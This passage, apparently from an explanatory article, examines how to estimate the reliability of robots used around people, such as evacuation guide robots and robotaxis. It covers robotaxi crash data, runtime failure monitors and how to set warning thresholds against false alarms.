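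Simulation can cover many more missions than drills can, including combinations of events that nobody would stage. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that puts a driving system in realistic traffic to look for dangerous situations its designers have not anticipated. In about 6,000 runs, the open-source system Autoware Universe crashed roughly once every 240 miles, or about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The researchers gave the system correct information about surrounding vehicles and traffic lights, so the test covered its planning but not the errors its sensors would have made.

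A simulator can quickly expose a poor system, but it gives much weaker evidence that a good system is reliable, because the remaining failures may involve something the simulator leaves out. A simulated evacuation counts towards the 30,000 only if the virtual smoke affects the virtual camera as real smoke would affect a real camera, and checking this requires tests in real smoke.

Developers can combine these kinds of evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) recommends a similar approach that starts with an explicit claim about what the system will do and under which conditions, on the grounds that no system can be dependable in every respect and under every condition. For a guide robot, the claim might be that it will not lead people towards heat above a stated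 temperature on floors surveyed within the past month. This claim is much narrower than the 2016 demand for perfection in all situations, but an engineer can gather evidence for it.

A safety case also relies on judgement, and any doubt about that judgement has to be counted in the failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who states both a failure rate and a degree of confidence in it. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a robot fails on fewer than 1 mission in 10,000. If the expert is wrong, the robot could, in the worst case, fail on every mission. A cautious owner would then have to plan for a failure rate of about 1 in 100, almost all of it due to the expert's 1% doubt.

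Even a short test greatly reduces the effect of that doubt, because a robot that often failed would be very unlikely to complete 300 missions without a failure. After such a run, the worst-case allowance for the 1% of doubt falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 80,000, and the owner can plan for a total failure rate of roughly 1 in 9,000. The 300 missions alone would have shown only that the rate was probably below 1 in 100.

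This is the best reason to combine kinds of evidence, and it makes useful claims about guide robots achievable, provided the expert's 99% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining evidence lets engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but they conclude that the increase isn't enough for the most extreme requirements.

### Why learned components are harder

Many modern robots recognise doors, people and obstacles with neural networks, which engineers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. This weakens most of the methods above. Nobody can write a complete specification of what an open door looks like, so engineers can formally verify much less. They can prove limited properties, such as that slightly dimmer lighting won't change the network's answer for a given image, but this doesn't show that the answer was right.

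The failures depend on combinations of inputs that nobody listed. A network might recognise glass doors and orange emergency lights, yet mistake the reflection of an orange light in a glass door for fire. An engineer can't write a test for that combination without first thinking of it. Random testing will find it only if the test images include it, and both the training and test images may lack it if they come from the same buildings. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* describes how Amazon's Zoox recalled more than a hundred robotaxis in July 2026 after a failure to identify smoke.

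Butler and Finelli's basic calculation assumes a constant chance of failure per input, but a network that has been shown mostly clear corridors may err rarely for months and then err on nearly every image once there is smoke. A backup network may not help much, because two networks trained on the same pictures can fail on the same inputs. Retraining can fix a known error and introduce others, so it is risky to treat one version's clean test record as evidence that the next is reliable.

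### Early records from robots in the field

Operating records show how often machines have failed in real use, but they include only the failures that someone chose to count. *How UGVs Physically Fail in the Field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) combines ten studies of ground robots in search-and-rescue and military work, including the response at the World Trade Center in 2001. The robots ran for an average of 6 to 20 hours before failing. At those rates, a ten-minute mission would fail once in every 36 to 120 attempts.

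The study is old, and robots have improved since. It counted breakdowns, such as damaged tracks and lost radio links, but did not measure harm to people. Human operators drove these robots and could usually see that one had stopped working. A guide robot that led people the wrong way without any sign of malfunction would not have counted as a physical failure.

Alemzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, examined 10,624 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration received about surgical robots between 2000 and 2013. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Hospitals and manufacturers don't report every incident, and a report of a death doesn't establish that the robot caused it. The reports therefore show that there were many malfunctions, but they are a poor basis for calculating how often robots cause operations to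 go wrong.

### Robotaxi crash rates

Robotaxis have a much larger and more recent record than rescue robots. Like guide robots, they work among bystanders who cannot take over the controls. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required operators to report crashes but not mileage, so its data alone can't give a crash rate.

Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so others can calculate its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues did so for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers on its Safety Impact page, using methods from peer-reviewed papers by its researchers. The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims, and Future Transport News gives the number of claims. For Tesla, journalists have combined crash reports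 with approximate mileage, as in Jalopnik's *Tesla's Texas Robotaxis Crash 4 Times More Often Than A Human Driver*.

| Record | Distance | What it counts | Robotaxis | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, on Waymo | About 50 million miles, 2021–2024 | Crashes that a reasonable person would or might report to police | 1.28 per million miles | 4.06 per million miles |
| Waymo | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | Crashes with any reported injury | 0.67 per million miles | 3.77 per million miles |
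| Waymo | 271.3 million miles, to June 2026 | Crashes with serious injury or death | 0.01 per million miles | 0.21 per million miles |
| Swiss Re and Waymo | 25.3 million miles | Liability claims for injury | 2 claims | About 25 over the same distance |
| Jalopnik, on Tesla | About 800,000 miles, to early 2026 | All crashes reported to NHTSA | 17.5 per million miles | No figure on the same basis |

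The IIHS comparison depends on which crashes count. Robotaxi operators had to report even very light contact, while human drivers often don't report much worse crashes. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the operators' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They excluded crashes on private land and crashes with a human driving. Of the 736 remaining crashes, which involved several companies, they judged 159 reportable or possibly reportable. Waymo's cars were in 64 of these while driving without a human, a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities.

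The difference varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on only two Waymo crashes. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

The comparison leaves out freeways for both groups but doesn't match all other conditions. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Nobody has published the mileage that would show how much of Waymo's advantage comes from driving on slower streets. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Their paper is a preprint,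 and its results don't extend to other companies or to cities where Waymo hasn't operated.

Waymo's own figures cover more than five times the distance, and the company publishes the underlying data so that others can check the figures. It adjusts the human crash rates to reflect the districts where its cars drive most, and it raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes. Earlier peer-reviewed work by Kusano and colleagues gave similar results, with 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026).

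Empty cars make the injury figures harder to interpret. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while about half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Jang compared crashes of driverless cars from several companies with crashes of human-driven cars. Someone was injured in 14% of the crashes involving an empty driverless car, 44% of those involving an occupied one and 66% of the human-driven cars' crashes. Counting only occupied cars reduced the apparent difference in injuries by about 42%. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that its cars are in 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle, which is good evidence that empty seats don't explain the whole advantage.

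Jang also found weaknesses in the reports themselves. Operators tow their cars when the automated system can't restart, even after minor damage, so counting towed vehicles makes robotaxi crashes look worse than they were. Other gaps make the operators' safety records look better than they are. When Jang used a language model to read the operators' accounts, it labelled 7.5% of injury crashes as not worth reporting because the account never mentioned the injury. Teoh and colleagues relied partly on the same accounts, though they checked NHTSA's separate entry for airbags. IIHS itself calls for improvements to the federal monitoring system in its release *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

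Even this record is too short to prove that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the IIHS data were involved in one fatal crash per 45 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. Waymo had none in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, which is a good record, but an average human driver could easily have matched it by luck. Any fatal crash, whoever caused it, increases the distance required. Waymo says that it still hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference in fatal crashes.

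Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on crash reports to NHTSA. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, 88% and 92% fewer than Swiss Re's data predicted for human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports reductions of 86% and 90% compared with people driving newer cars. Two injury claims is a small number, but chance alone would rarely produce so few when 25 were expected. Liability claims mostly concern harm for which someone holds Waymo responsible, so they provide little evidence about crashes that other drivers caused. Waymo also took part in the study and has an interest in the result.

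None of these records captures every kind of harm. A TechCrunch investigation, reported by Engadget, found dozens of injuries in 2025 among people testing Waymo and Zoox cars, including sprains and whiplash from sudden braking. Crash counts exclude hard braking that doesn't lead to a collision, and they include a robotaxi that stops and blocks traffic only if someone hits it.

Tesla's robotaxi crash figures look much worse than Waymo's, but they are harder to interpret. Jalopnik counts 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, and compares this with Tesla's estimate that an average driver has a minor incident every 229,000 miles. The claim that Tesla's robotaxis crash four times as often as people do comes from this comparison.

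Some of those 14 crashes may have been too minor for a human driver to report. If only 22% were serious enough, as in the IIHS sample of other companies' crashes, three would remain, or about 3.8 per million miles. That is close to the human rate that Teoh and colleagues calculated. This adjustment is probably too generous to Tesla, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025 and should have received fewer trivial reports afterwards. Jacobs notes in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* that Tesla's cars also carried safety monitors who could intervene, and that the company blacked out much of the detail in its reports. The monitors presumably prevented some crashes. The record gives good reason for concern, but it is too small and too heavily redacted to support an exact ratio between Tesla's crash rate and that of human drivers.

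Crash totals can't show how much of Waymo's lead over Tesla comes from its more varied sensors, because the two companies also differ in their software, their experience and the areas where they operate. Dissimilar sensors should still help, for the reasons that apply to any redundant system.

A guide robot would struggle to build a record like Waymo's. Robotaxis gather evidence during ordinary service, in traffic much like what they will encounter the next day, while a guide robot may be in place for years before its first real evacuation. Robotaxi researchers also have decades of data on human drivers for comparison. Guide robot researchers would first have to measure how often people fail to find their own way out.

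## How a robot detects its own malfunction

Testing can't rule out every failure, so a robot has to detect the remaining ones to warn people about them. Engineers use the term *runtime monitor* for a component that checks a robot for failures during operation.

Two numbers describe a monitor's performance. The first, *d*, is the share of failures it detects, and the rest are *missed failures*. The second, *f*, is the share of sound missions on which it raises a *false alarm*. A lamp that was always red would detect every failure but also raise a false alarm on every sound mission, so one number means little without the other.

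### Checks on the hardware

The simplest monitors check that each part is still running. In a *heartbeat* check, a program sends a short message at fixed intervals, perhaps ten times a second, and a separate timer raises an alarm if several messages in a row don't arrive. This would catch the guide robot whose software froze with one arm pointing down the wrong corridor. The timer needs its own chip and connection to the warning lamp, because a frozen computer can't switch the lamp on.

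Other hardware checks compare a measurement with fixed limits. A battery voltage below the limit means power is running out, and a motor that draws a large current without turning has probably jammed. A camera that produces exactly the same image twice has probably frozen, since real images always contain some random variation.

These checks need few resources, but they show only that a part is running. A program can send every heartbeat on time while steering people towards a locked door, and a camera covered in soot can still send new images many times a second.

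### Comparing readings with predictions

A sensor reading can be within its normal limits and still be wrong for the situation. Engineers therefore use a model of the robot to predict the reading, then subtract the prediction from the actual reading. The difference, called the *residual*, should stay close to zero while everything works.

Suppose the wheels turn far enough to carry the robot 1 metre, but the lidar shows that the wall ahead is only 0.6 metres closer. The difference, called the residual, is 0.4 metres. If random measurement errors normally produce residuals with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, this one is four standard deviations from zero. Random error alone would produce a residual that large about once in 16,000 checks, so the wheels have probably slipped or one of the sensors is wrong.

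The engineer has to decide how large a residual should trigger an alarm. Random error exceeds a limit of three standard deviations in only 0.27% of checks, but a robot that checks ten times a second makes 6,000 checks in a ten-minute mission and would raise about 16 false alarms. A limit of five standard deviations would reduce this to one false alarm in about 290 missions, but the robot would miss most errors much smaller than half a metre.

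Averaging makes small, persistent errors easier to detect. The average of 25 residuals has a standard deviation of 0.02 metres (0.1/√25), so a steady error of 0.15 metres stands out. At ten checks a second, collecting 25 residuals delays detection by 2.5 seconds. These calculations assume that the random errors are independent and that the model is right. On a wet floor, the wheels may slip in a way the model doesn't include, and the residuals will grow even though nothing is broken.

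### Cross-checking sensors

As with redundant channels, a third source can show which of two conflicting readings is wrong. If the lidar and the camera agree on how far the robot has moved but the wheel count differs, the wheel count is probably wrong. The robot can then ignore that count and carry on, or warn people if it can't navigate without it.

Cross-checks can also reveal that an undamaged sensor has become useless. In dense smoke, a lidar may show a solid surface two metres ahead because the smoke scatters its laser, while radar shows an open corridor. This pattern is a good sign of smoke. But cross-checks miss common-cause failures that leave the sensors in agreement.

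### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can use a formula to predict a distance, but not the next camera image. If a robot relies on neural networks, a monitor can instead measure how much an input differs from the data on which the network works well.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses two small networks to score how unfamiliar a robot's inputs are. One network has random settings that never change, and the researchers train the other to reproduce its outputs on data from successful runs. The trained network therefore produces similar outputs to the random one on familiar inputs but not on unfamiliar ones, and the size of the gap serves as the score.

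A robot may still work well in an unfamiliar situation, as a guide robot might on a new carpet. In tests by Römer and colleagues, an older detector that measured how far inputs were from clusters of familiar ones raised false alarms on 76% of successful runs. A robot that works only in fires is especially prone to false alarms, because every real fire will differ from the drills. A detector that looks for unfamiliar inputs can also miss a failure, since the corridor that leads to a walled-up staircase may look like hundreds of corridors in the training data.

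### A detector for learned robot control

A monitor can also use signals from inside the network that controls the robot. Many recent robot arms run on a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes in camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer", and produces movements. According to *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025), these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30–60% at new ones. Training a separate failure detector for every task would be impractical, so the researchers built one detector for all of them.

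The detector's input is a long list of numbers from the model's final layer, taken just before the model converts its calculations into a movement. In simulations, Gu and colleagues found that these lists differed between successful and failing runs in a similar way across tasks. In one run, the numbers moved into the region typical of failures after the robot dropped a pot.

A small two-layer network turns each list into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up these numbers during the run to get a failure score. Another version uses a network with a memory of earlier steps instead of a running total. For training, the researchers only have to label each run as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. Training raises the score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. The detector adds less than a millisecond to each step.

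The researchers tested the detector in two simulators and on a physical robot arm. The arm attempted 13 tasks, including closing a door, putting a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth, and the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each. In every test, they kept some tasks out of the training data to see whether the detector would work on new ones.

Accuracy here is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 50%. In simulation, the two-layer version averaged 81% on familiar tasks and 78% on new ones. The best alternative averaged 74% on new tasks. On the physical arm, the two-layer version reached 87% on familiar tasks but only 64% on new ones. The researchers suspect that the physical tasks were more varied, so their failures had less in common.

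One simulator that Gu and colleagues used stopped successful runs as soon as the robot finished but let failed runs continue to the time limit. A useless detector that only counted seconds would therefore have separated them perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing all runs of a task at the same moment, no later than the end of the shortest run.

The detector often raised its alarm before the moment when a person should have taken over, as judged from recordings of failed runs. With one model in simulation, it flagged 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably recognising situations in which that model tends to fail rather than mistakes in progress. In the examples from the physical arm, the alarm came only after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its gripper.

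For a guide robot, this difference in timing could decide whether a warning is useful. People can choose another route if the alarm sounds at the first junction, but once they reach a dead end they can already see that something is wrong.

### Setting a threshold from past runs

Turning a failure score into a warning requires a threshold. SAFE sets this threshold by *conformal calibration*, using the scores of past successful runs.

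Suppose an engineer has records of 99 successful runs and will accept a false alarm on 5% of future successful runs. An alarm can go off at any point in a run, so the engineer takes the highest score from each run. The threshold is the 95th smallest of these 99 scores, and the robot raises an alarm whenever its score exceeds it.

This works because, if a new successful run resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, a 5 in 100 chance. The detector only has to score every run in the same way. With *n* past runs and a permitted false-alarm rate of α, the threshold is the *k*th smallest score, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

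The number of past runs limits how low the permitted rate can be. For a rate of 1%, the engineer would use the highest of the 99 scores. For anything lower, the engineer would need a 100th score, which doesn't exist. Römer and colleagues calibrated their detector on 10 successful runs for each physical task, so the lowest rate they could guarantee was 1 in 11, or about 9%.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have collected. One set might give a threshold with a true false-alarm rate of 3%, and another might give one with 8%.

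SAFE's version of the method uses a threshold that changes over time. Its score is a running total, which rises even in successful runs, so a fixed threshold would be too high at the start and too low at the end. Gu and colleagues take the average score of successful runs at each moment and add a margin wide enough to keep the required share of past runs below the threshold throughout.

The guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. If all 99 runs took place in clear corridors, smoke might raise the scores of missions that are going well. If it pushed half of those scores over the threshold, the false-alarm rate would be 50%, whatever rate the engineer had permitted. SAFE had a milder form of this problem, as its false-alarm rate on tasks absent from the calibration data exceeded the permitted rate in three of five sets of tests.

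Even when the guarantee holds, it limits only false alarms. The engineer set the threshold without using any failed runs, so the calculation cannot show how many failures the detector will miss. A detector that produced one random number per mission would pass calibration with a 5% false-alarm rate but detect only 5% of failures.

Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee has this limit, and that a guarantee about failures would require examples of failures. With 99 failed runs, an engineer could set the threshold just below the 5th smallest score and expect to miss about 5% of similar failures. But this threshold would guarantee no limit on the rate of false alarms, and the next failure might not resemble the 99. Collecting 99 realistic failures of a guide robot would also be slow, and dangerous if people were following it.

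### Newer detectors and harder tests

Römer and colleagues propose a detector that needs no failed runs for training. It combines the unfamiliarity score with a score for how scattered the robot's plans are. At each step, the control network proposes many possible movements. If the robot can pass an obstacle on either side, the proposals should form two clear groups, but if they point in all directions, the network probably has no good option. The detector raises an alarm only when both scores are high.

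Across three simulated and two physical tasks, the detector caught 91% of failures, on average 30% of the way through the time allowed. It also raised false alarms on 35% of successful runs. The researchers' guarantee doesn't cover the type of threshold used to get these results. With a type it does cover, false alarms fell to 16% of successful runs, but the detector caught only 72% of failures.

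*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of input as SAFE but changes the training. SAFE treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the moments before anything went wrong. Hide-and-Seek instead learns to give the worst moment of a failed run a higher failure score than the worst moment of a successful one. It also learns to separate the part of a failed run before the score rises most sharply from the part after.

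*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) uses camera images instead of the control network's internal numbers to detect failures. One part of the monitor assesses from the current image whether the robot is failing. The other predicts the outcome of the robot's next planned movements and assesses it before the robot makes them. Either part can raise the alarm.

The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. Guessing gives 50%. Each number comes from a separate set of tests. The SAFE figures are for the version with a running total.

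| Who ran the tests | Detector | Simulated tests | Physical tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Römer and colleagues | Their two-score detector | 66%, 73%, 71% | 85%, 96% |
| Park and colleagues, on new tasks | SAFE | 78%, 80%, 64% | 80%, 88% |
| Park and colleagues, on new tasks | Hide-and-Seek | 83%, 89%, 71% | 91%, 97% |
| Liu and colleagues | SAFE | 69%, 87%, 67%, 56% | 69%, 89%, 68% |
| Liu and colleagues | ReAP | 77%, 87%, 79%, 78% | 71%, 90%, 80% |

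Hide-and-Seek and ReAP did better than SAFE in most of these tests, but each new detector's developers ran the comparison themselves. The three groups used different tasks and allowed different false-alarm rates, so their figures aren't comparable with one another. Some of the gaps are also tiny. Liu and colleagues had 40 test runs for each physical task, so misjudging one run would change a score by more than the difference between 89% and 90%.

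In simulation, ReAP also raised its first alarm earlier, on average about 40% of the way through a failed run, compared with 59% for SAFE. These averages count a missed failure as 100%.

The physical results in the table are no worse than the simulated ones, despite SAFE's poor result on the physical arm. This may be because a detector works better on new tasks that closely resemble the old ones, whether the robot is real or simulated. Park's group, for example, used two sets of physical tasks, Cube and Kitchen, while SAFE's original test spread 13 tasks over doors, cloth, cups and buttons.

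In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under changed conditions, such as clutter, different lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. As a remedy, they add deliberately altered runs to the training and calibration data. They report an F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

In simulation, SAFECAST raised SAFE's F1 from 0.71 to 0.75 with one control model and from 0.86 to 0.87 with another. On a physical arm, it raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.54 with one model and from 0.75 to 0.81 with another. But declaring every physical run a failure would have scored 0.73 and 0.77, respectively, so SAFE did worse than this baseline with both models, and SAFECAST beat it with only one. The baseline's F1 is high because most runs failed, but the result is still poor for a robot that must work in unfamiliar conditions.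 Rajaprakash and colleagues add that SAFECAST doesn't restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary changes.

These experiments tested robots that handle objects, not robots that guide people. They show that a learned detector can perform much better than chance in conditions similar to those it was trained in, but conditions in a fire are unlikely to be similar.

### What a robot's own checks miss

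A monitor that relies on the same damaged sensor as the robot is subject to the same sensor errors. If a heat sensor sticks at 20°C, the navigation program will plan a route through a fire, and a monitor that reads that sensor will approve the route.

A wrong map can also pass every check if it matches what the robot senses. Suppose a guide robot's software places it on the third floor when it is on the second, and the two floors have the same layout. Every wall is where the map shows it, so the residuals stay near zero and the sensor readings all agree. The robot may discover the mistake only when it reaches a spot where one floor has an exit and the other doesn't.

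A robot's software may not account for some hazards at all, as a 2026 robotaxi recall shows. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox robotaxis whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* quotes the company's account of the incident that led to the recall. On June 20, a robotaxi met heavy smoke from a fire in a lane that nobody had marked off with cones. It entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped.

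The Zoox car was empty and nobody was hurt, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the software update added smoke detection, which suggests that the earlier software could not reliably identify smoke. If so, a check of the car's cameras and brakes could have found no fault.

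The other recall concerned flooded roads. It covered 3,791 driving systems, whose software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water, according to NHTSA's letter to Waymo (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that entering an impassable flooded road can cause a loss of control. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) traces the recall to an April 20 incident with an empty car and reports that Waymo restricted the cars' operations while working on a permanent fix.

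Slowing down suggests that the software responded to something about the road, but not strongly enough to stop the car. The monitor must therefore detect that a situation is unusual and also determine whether the robot can handle it.

A robot's confidence in its own decisions is a weak indicator of whether it is malfunctioning. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), on the robotaxi company Avride, describes software that might make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". A monitor that raised an alarm only when confidence was low would miss such errors.

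### What an independent monitor adds and costs

An independent monitor has its own sensors, computer and power supply, and ideally its own source of information. In a guide robot, a separate heat sensor could show that the main one is stuck at 20°C. A radio beacon on each floor could show that the robot is on the wrong floor, and the building's fire alarm system could report smoke beyond the next corner.

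A monitor helps more when the failures it misses are different from those the robot's own checks miss. Suppose the robot's checks catch 80% of failures. A monitor that catches 80% of the rest raises the total to 96%. If the monitor uses the same camera and map as the robot, it might catch only 10% of the rest, for a total of 82%. A beacon system has the same weakness if the owner sets it up from the same outdated plan that the robot uses.

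A malfunction detector can be partly independent of the system it monitors. The part of ReAP that evaluates the current image doesn't depend on the control network, and it takes about 10 milliseconds, compared with 67 for the control network. It can therefore raise an alarm without waiting for the robot's next plan. But it uses the same cameras as the control network, so soot on a lens would affect both.

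Adding monitors also adds false alarms. If two monitors each raise false alarms on 5% of sound missions, independently, at least one will do so on almost 10% (1 − 0.95²). When Römer and colleagues let either of their two scores raise the alarm, using the type of threshold that their guarantee covers, the detector caught 98% of failures instead of 72%. But its false alarms rose from 16% to 82% of successful runs.

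Some monitors are also too slow. Park and colleagues tested a general-purpose model that used video of the robot to detect failures. It took 2.3 seconds per step and was less accurate than Hide-and-Seek, which took a thousandth of a second. A person walking at 1.2 metres a second would cover almost 3 metres in 2.3 seconds.

The owner has to buy the extra monitoring hardware and maintain it for years between emergencies. The monitor can also fail, and a failed monitor looks the same as one that has found nothing wrong. The monitor therefore needs its own heartbeat check and regular tests with a deliberate fault, such as a covered camera, to confirm that the alarm still sounds.

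## When the robot should raise a warning

On most monitors, the failure scores of successful and failing missions overlap, so lowering the warning threshold to catch more failures also causes more false alarms. Conformal calibration can hold false alarms to a chosen rate, but an engineer still has to choose that rate. The right rate depends on how often the robot fails and how much harm false alarms and missed failures each do.

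### Weighing a warning against silence

Suppose the fire guide is leading a dozen people from the third floor. If it is failing and they keep following it, they suffer an added harm *L*, perhaps by ending up at a locked door. If it is working and a false alarm makes them abandon it, they suffer an added harm *K*, because they must find their own way out. Let *L* be 100 and *K* be 5, so following a failing robot is 20 times as harmful as abandoning a working one. Nobody has measured these harms for a real guide robot, so these numbers and the failure and alarm rates below are illustrative.

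Now suppose that the evidence at some moment puts the chance that the robot is failing at *p*. If the robot stays silent, the expected added harm is pL. If it gives a warning and people leave, the expected added harm is (1 − p)K. A warning is the better choice when

pL > (1 − p)K, which rearranges to p > K/(K + L).

With L = 100 and K = 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 4.8%. The robot should therefore tell people to stop following it even when it is 95% likely to be working properly.

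The threshold should change as the group moves through the building. Near a marked staircase, people lose little by abandoning the robot. Once it has led them past the last exit sign they could read, K might be 50, and the threshold would rise to 33%. If the robot can point out another exit when it gives the warning, K is lower and the robot can warn people sooner.

The rule assumes that people obey every warning and otherwise keep following the robot, so a full calculation must also account for how people actually behave.

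### Why most warnings can be wrong

The chance of a failure after a warning depends on *q*, the chance that the robot fails on any given mission. Suppose the monitor detects 90% of failures (d = 0.9) and raises a false alarm on 5% of missions without a failure (f = 0.05). The table compares, over 10,000 missions, two robots that have this monitor but different failure rates.

| | Robot fails on 1 mission in 100 | Robot fails on 1 mission in 1,000 |
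|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 10 |
| Correct warnings | 90 | 9 |
| False alarms | 495 | about 500 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 15% | 1.8% |
| Harm that correct warnings prevent | 9,000 | 900 |
| Harm that false alarms cause | 2,475 | about 2,500 |

The share of warnings that are right is qd/(qd + (1 − q)f). For the less reliable robot, this is 15%, well above the 4.8% threshold, so its warnings are worth giving even though most of them are wrong. For the more reliable robot, false alarms do almost three times as much harm as the correct warnings prevent, so it would be better to turn its warnings off. With this monitor, warnings do as much harm as they prevent when a robot fails about once in 360 missions.

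People find it difficult to work out how likely an alarm is to be right. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that recognises 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, an alarm is right only 16% of the time. People tend to overlook how rare threats are, and they confuse the share of threats that set off an alarm with the share of alarms set off by a real threat.

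Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research by Wickens and Dixon suggesting that an automated aid may be worse than none if its reliability falls below about 70–75%. The fire guide's monitor is right on 95% of missions, yet it does more harm than good on the more reliable robot because nearly all of that robot's missions are sound.

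In dense smoke, either robot might fail on 1 mission in 20. With the same d and f, a warning would then be right almost half the time. Even if the smoke also caused false alarms on 50% of sound missions, a warning would still be right about 9% of the time and worth giving.

### Choosing a stricter or more sensitive setting

An engineer can make the more reliable robot's warnings useful by raising the threshold on the failure score. Suppose the scores of sound and failing missions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. The table shows three settings of the same monitor, with the net harm each prevents over 10,000 missions. A negative number means the warnings do more harm than good.

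| Setting | Failures detected (d) | False alarms (f) | Net harm prevented, 1 failure in 100 | Net harm prevented, 1 failure in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 64% | 0.5% | 6,150 | 390 |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 6,525 | −1,600 |
| Sensitive | 98% | 20% | −100 | −9,000 |

Of these settings, only the strict one helps the more reliable robot, and it misses more than a third of failures. To reduce both missed failures and false alarms, the engineer needs a better monitor or more readings, but people keep following the robot while it collects those readings.

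Designers of workplace alarms often set thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as a "fail-safe approach". Most of the resulting alarms are false.

### What false alarms do to later behaviour

People who experience many false alarms may respond more slowly to the next alarm or ignore it, which researchers call the *cry-wolf effect*. The warning rule does not include this effect, because K is only the harm from abandoning a working robot on one mission. If the same people will see the robot again, the harm from a false alarm is greater than K.

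Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which means acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, which here means carrying on as normal when there is no alarm. In theory, false alarms should reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. The gauge showed a failure in 40 of the 80 trials.

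One group had no alarm, another had a perfect one, and the other two had alarms that were right in 60% of trials. One of these imperfect alarms made 32 mistakes, all false alarms, and the other made 32, all misses. The participants knew which kind of mistake to expect.

The group with false alarms took an average of 1.91 seconds to report a failure, compared with 0.88 seconds for the group with misses and 0.82 seconds for people with no alarm. Even after a correct alarm, the group with false alarms took 1.69 seconds, compared with 0.37 for the group with misses. People in the false-alarm group were still listening to the alarm, since they reported 93% of the failures it caught, but they probably checked the gauge before responding. An evacuee has no gauge to check, so doubts about a warning could cause a much longer delay.

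The false alarms also damaged reliance. The alarm that gave them never missed a failure, so people could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even in trials when it stayed silent, they kept the target centred less well than people with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. Misses damaged only reliance, as people responded to the miss-prone alarm as quickly as to the perfect one.

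Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do wider damage partly because they are easier to notice than misses. That may not be the whole explanation, because *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2018) cites evidence that false alarms put people off more even when both mistakes look or sound alike.

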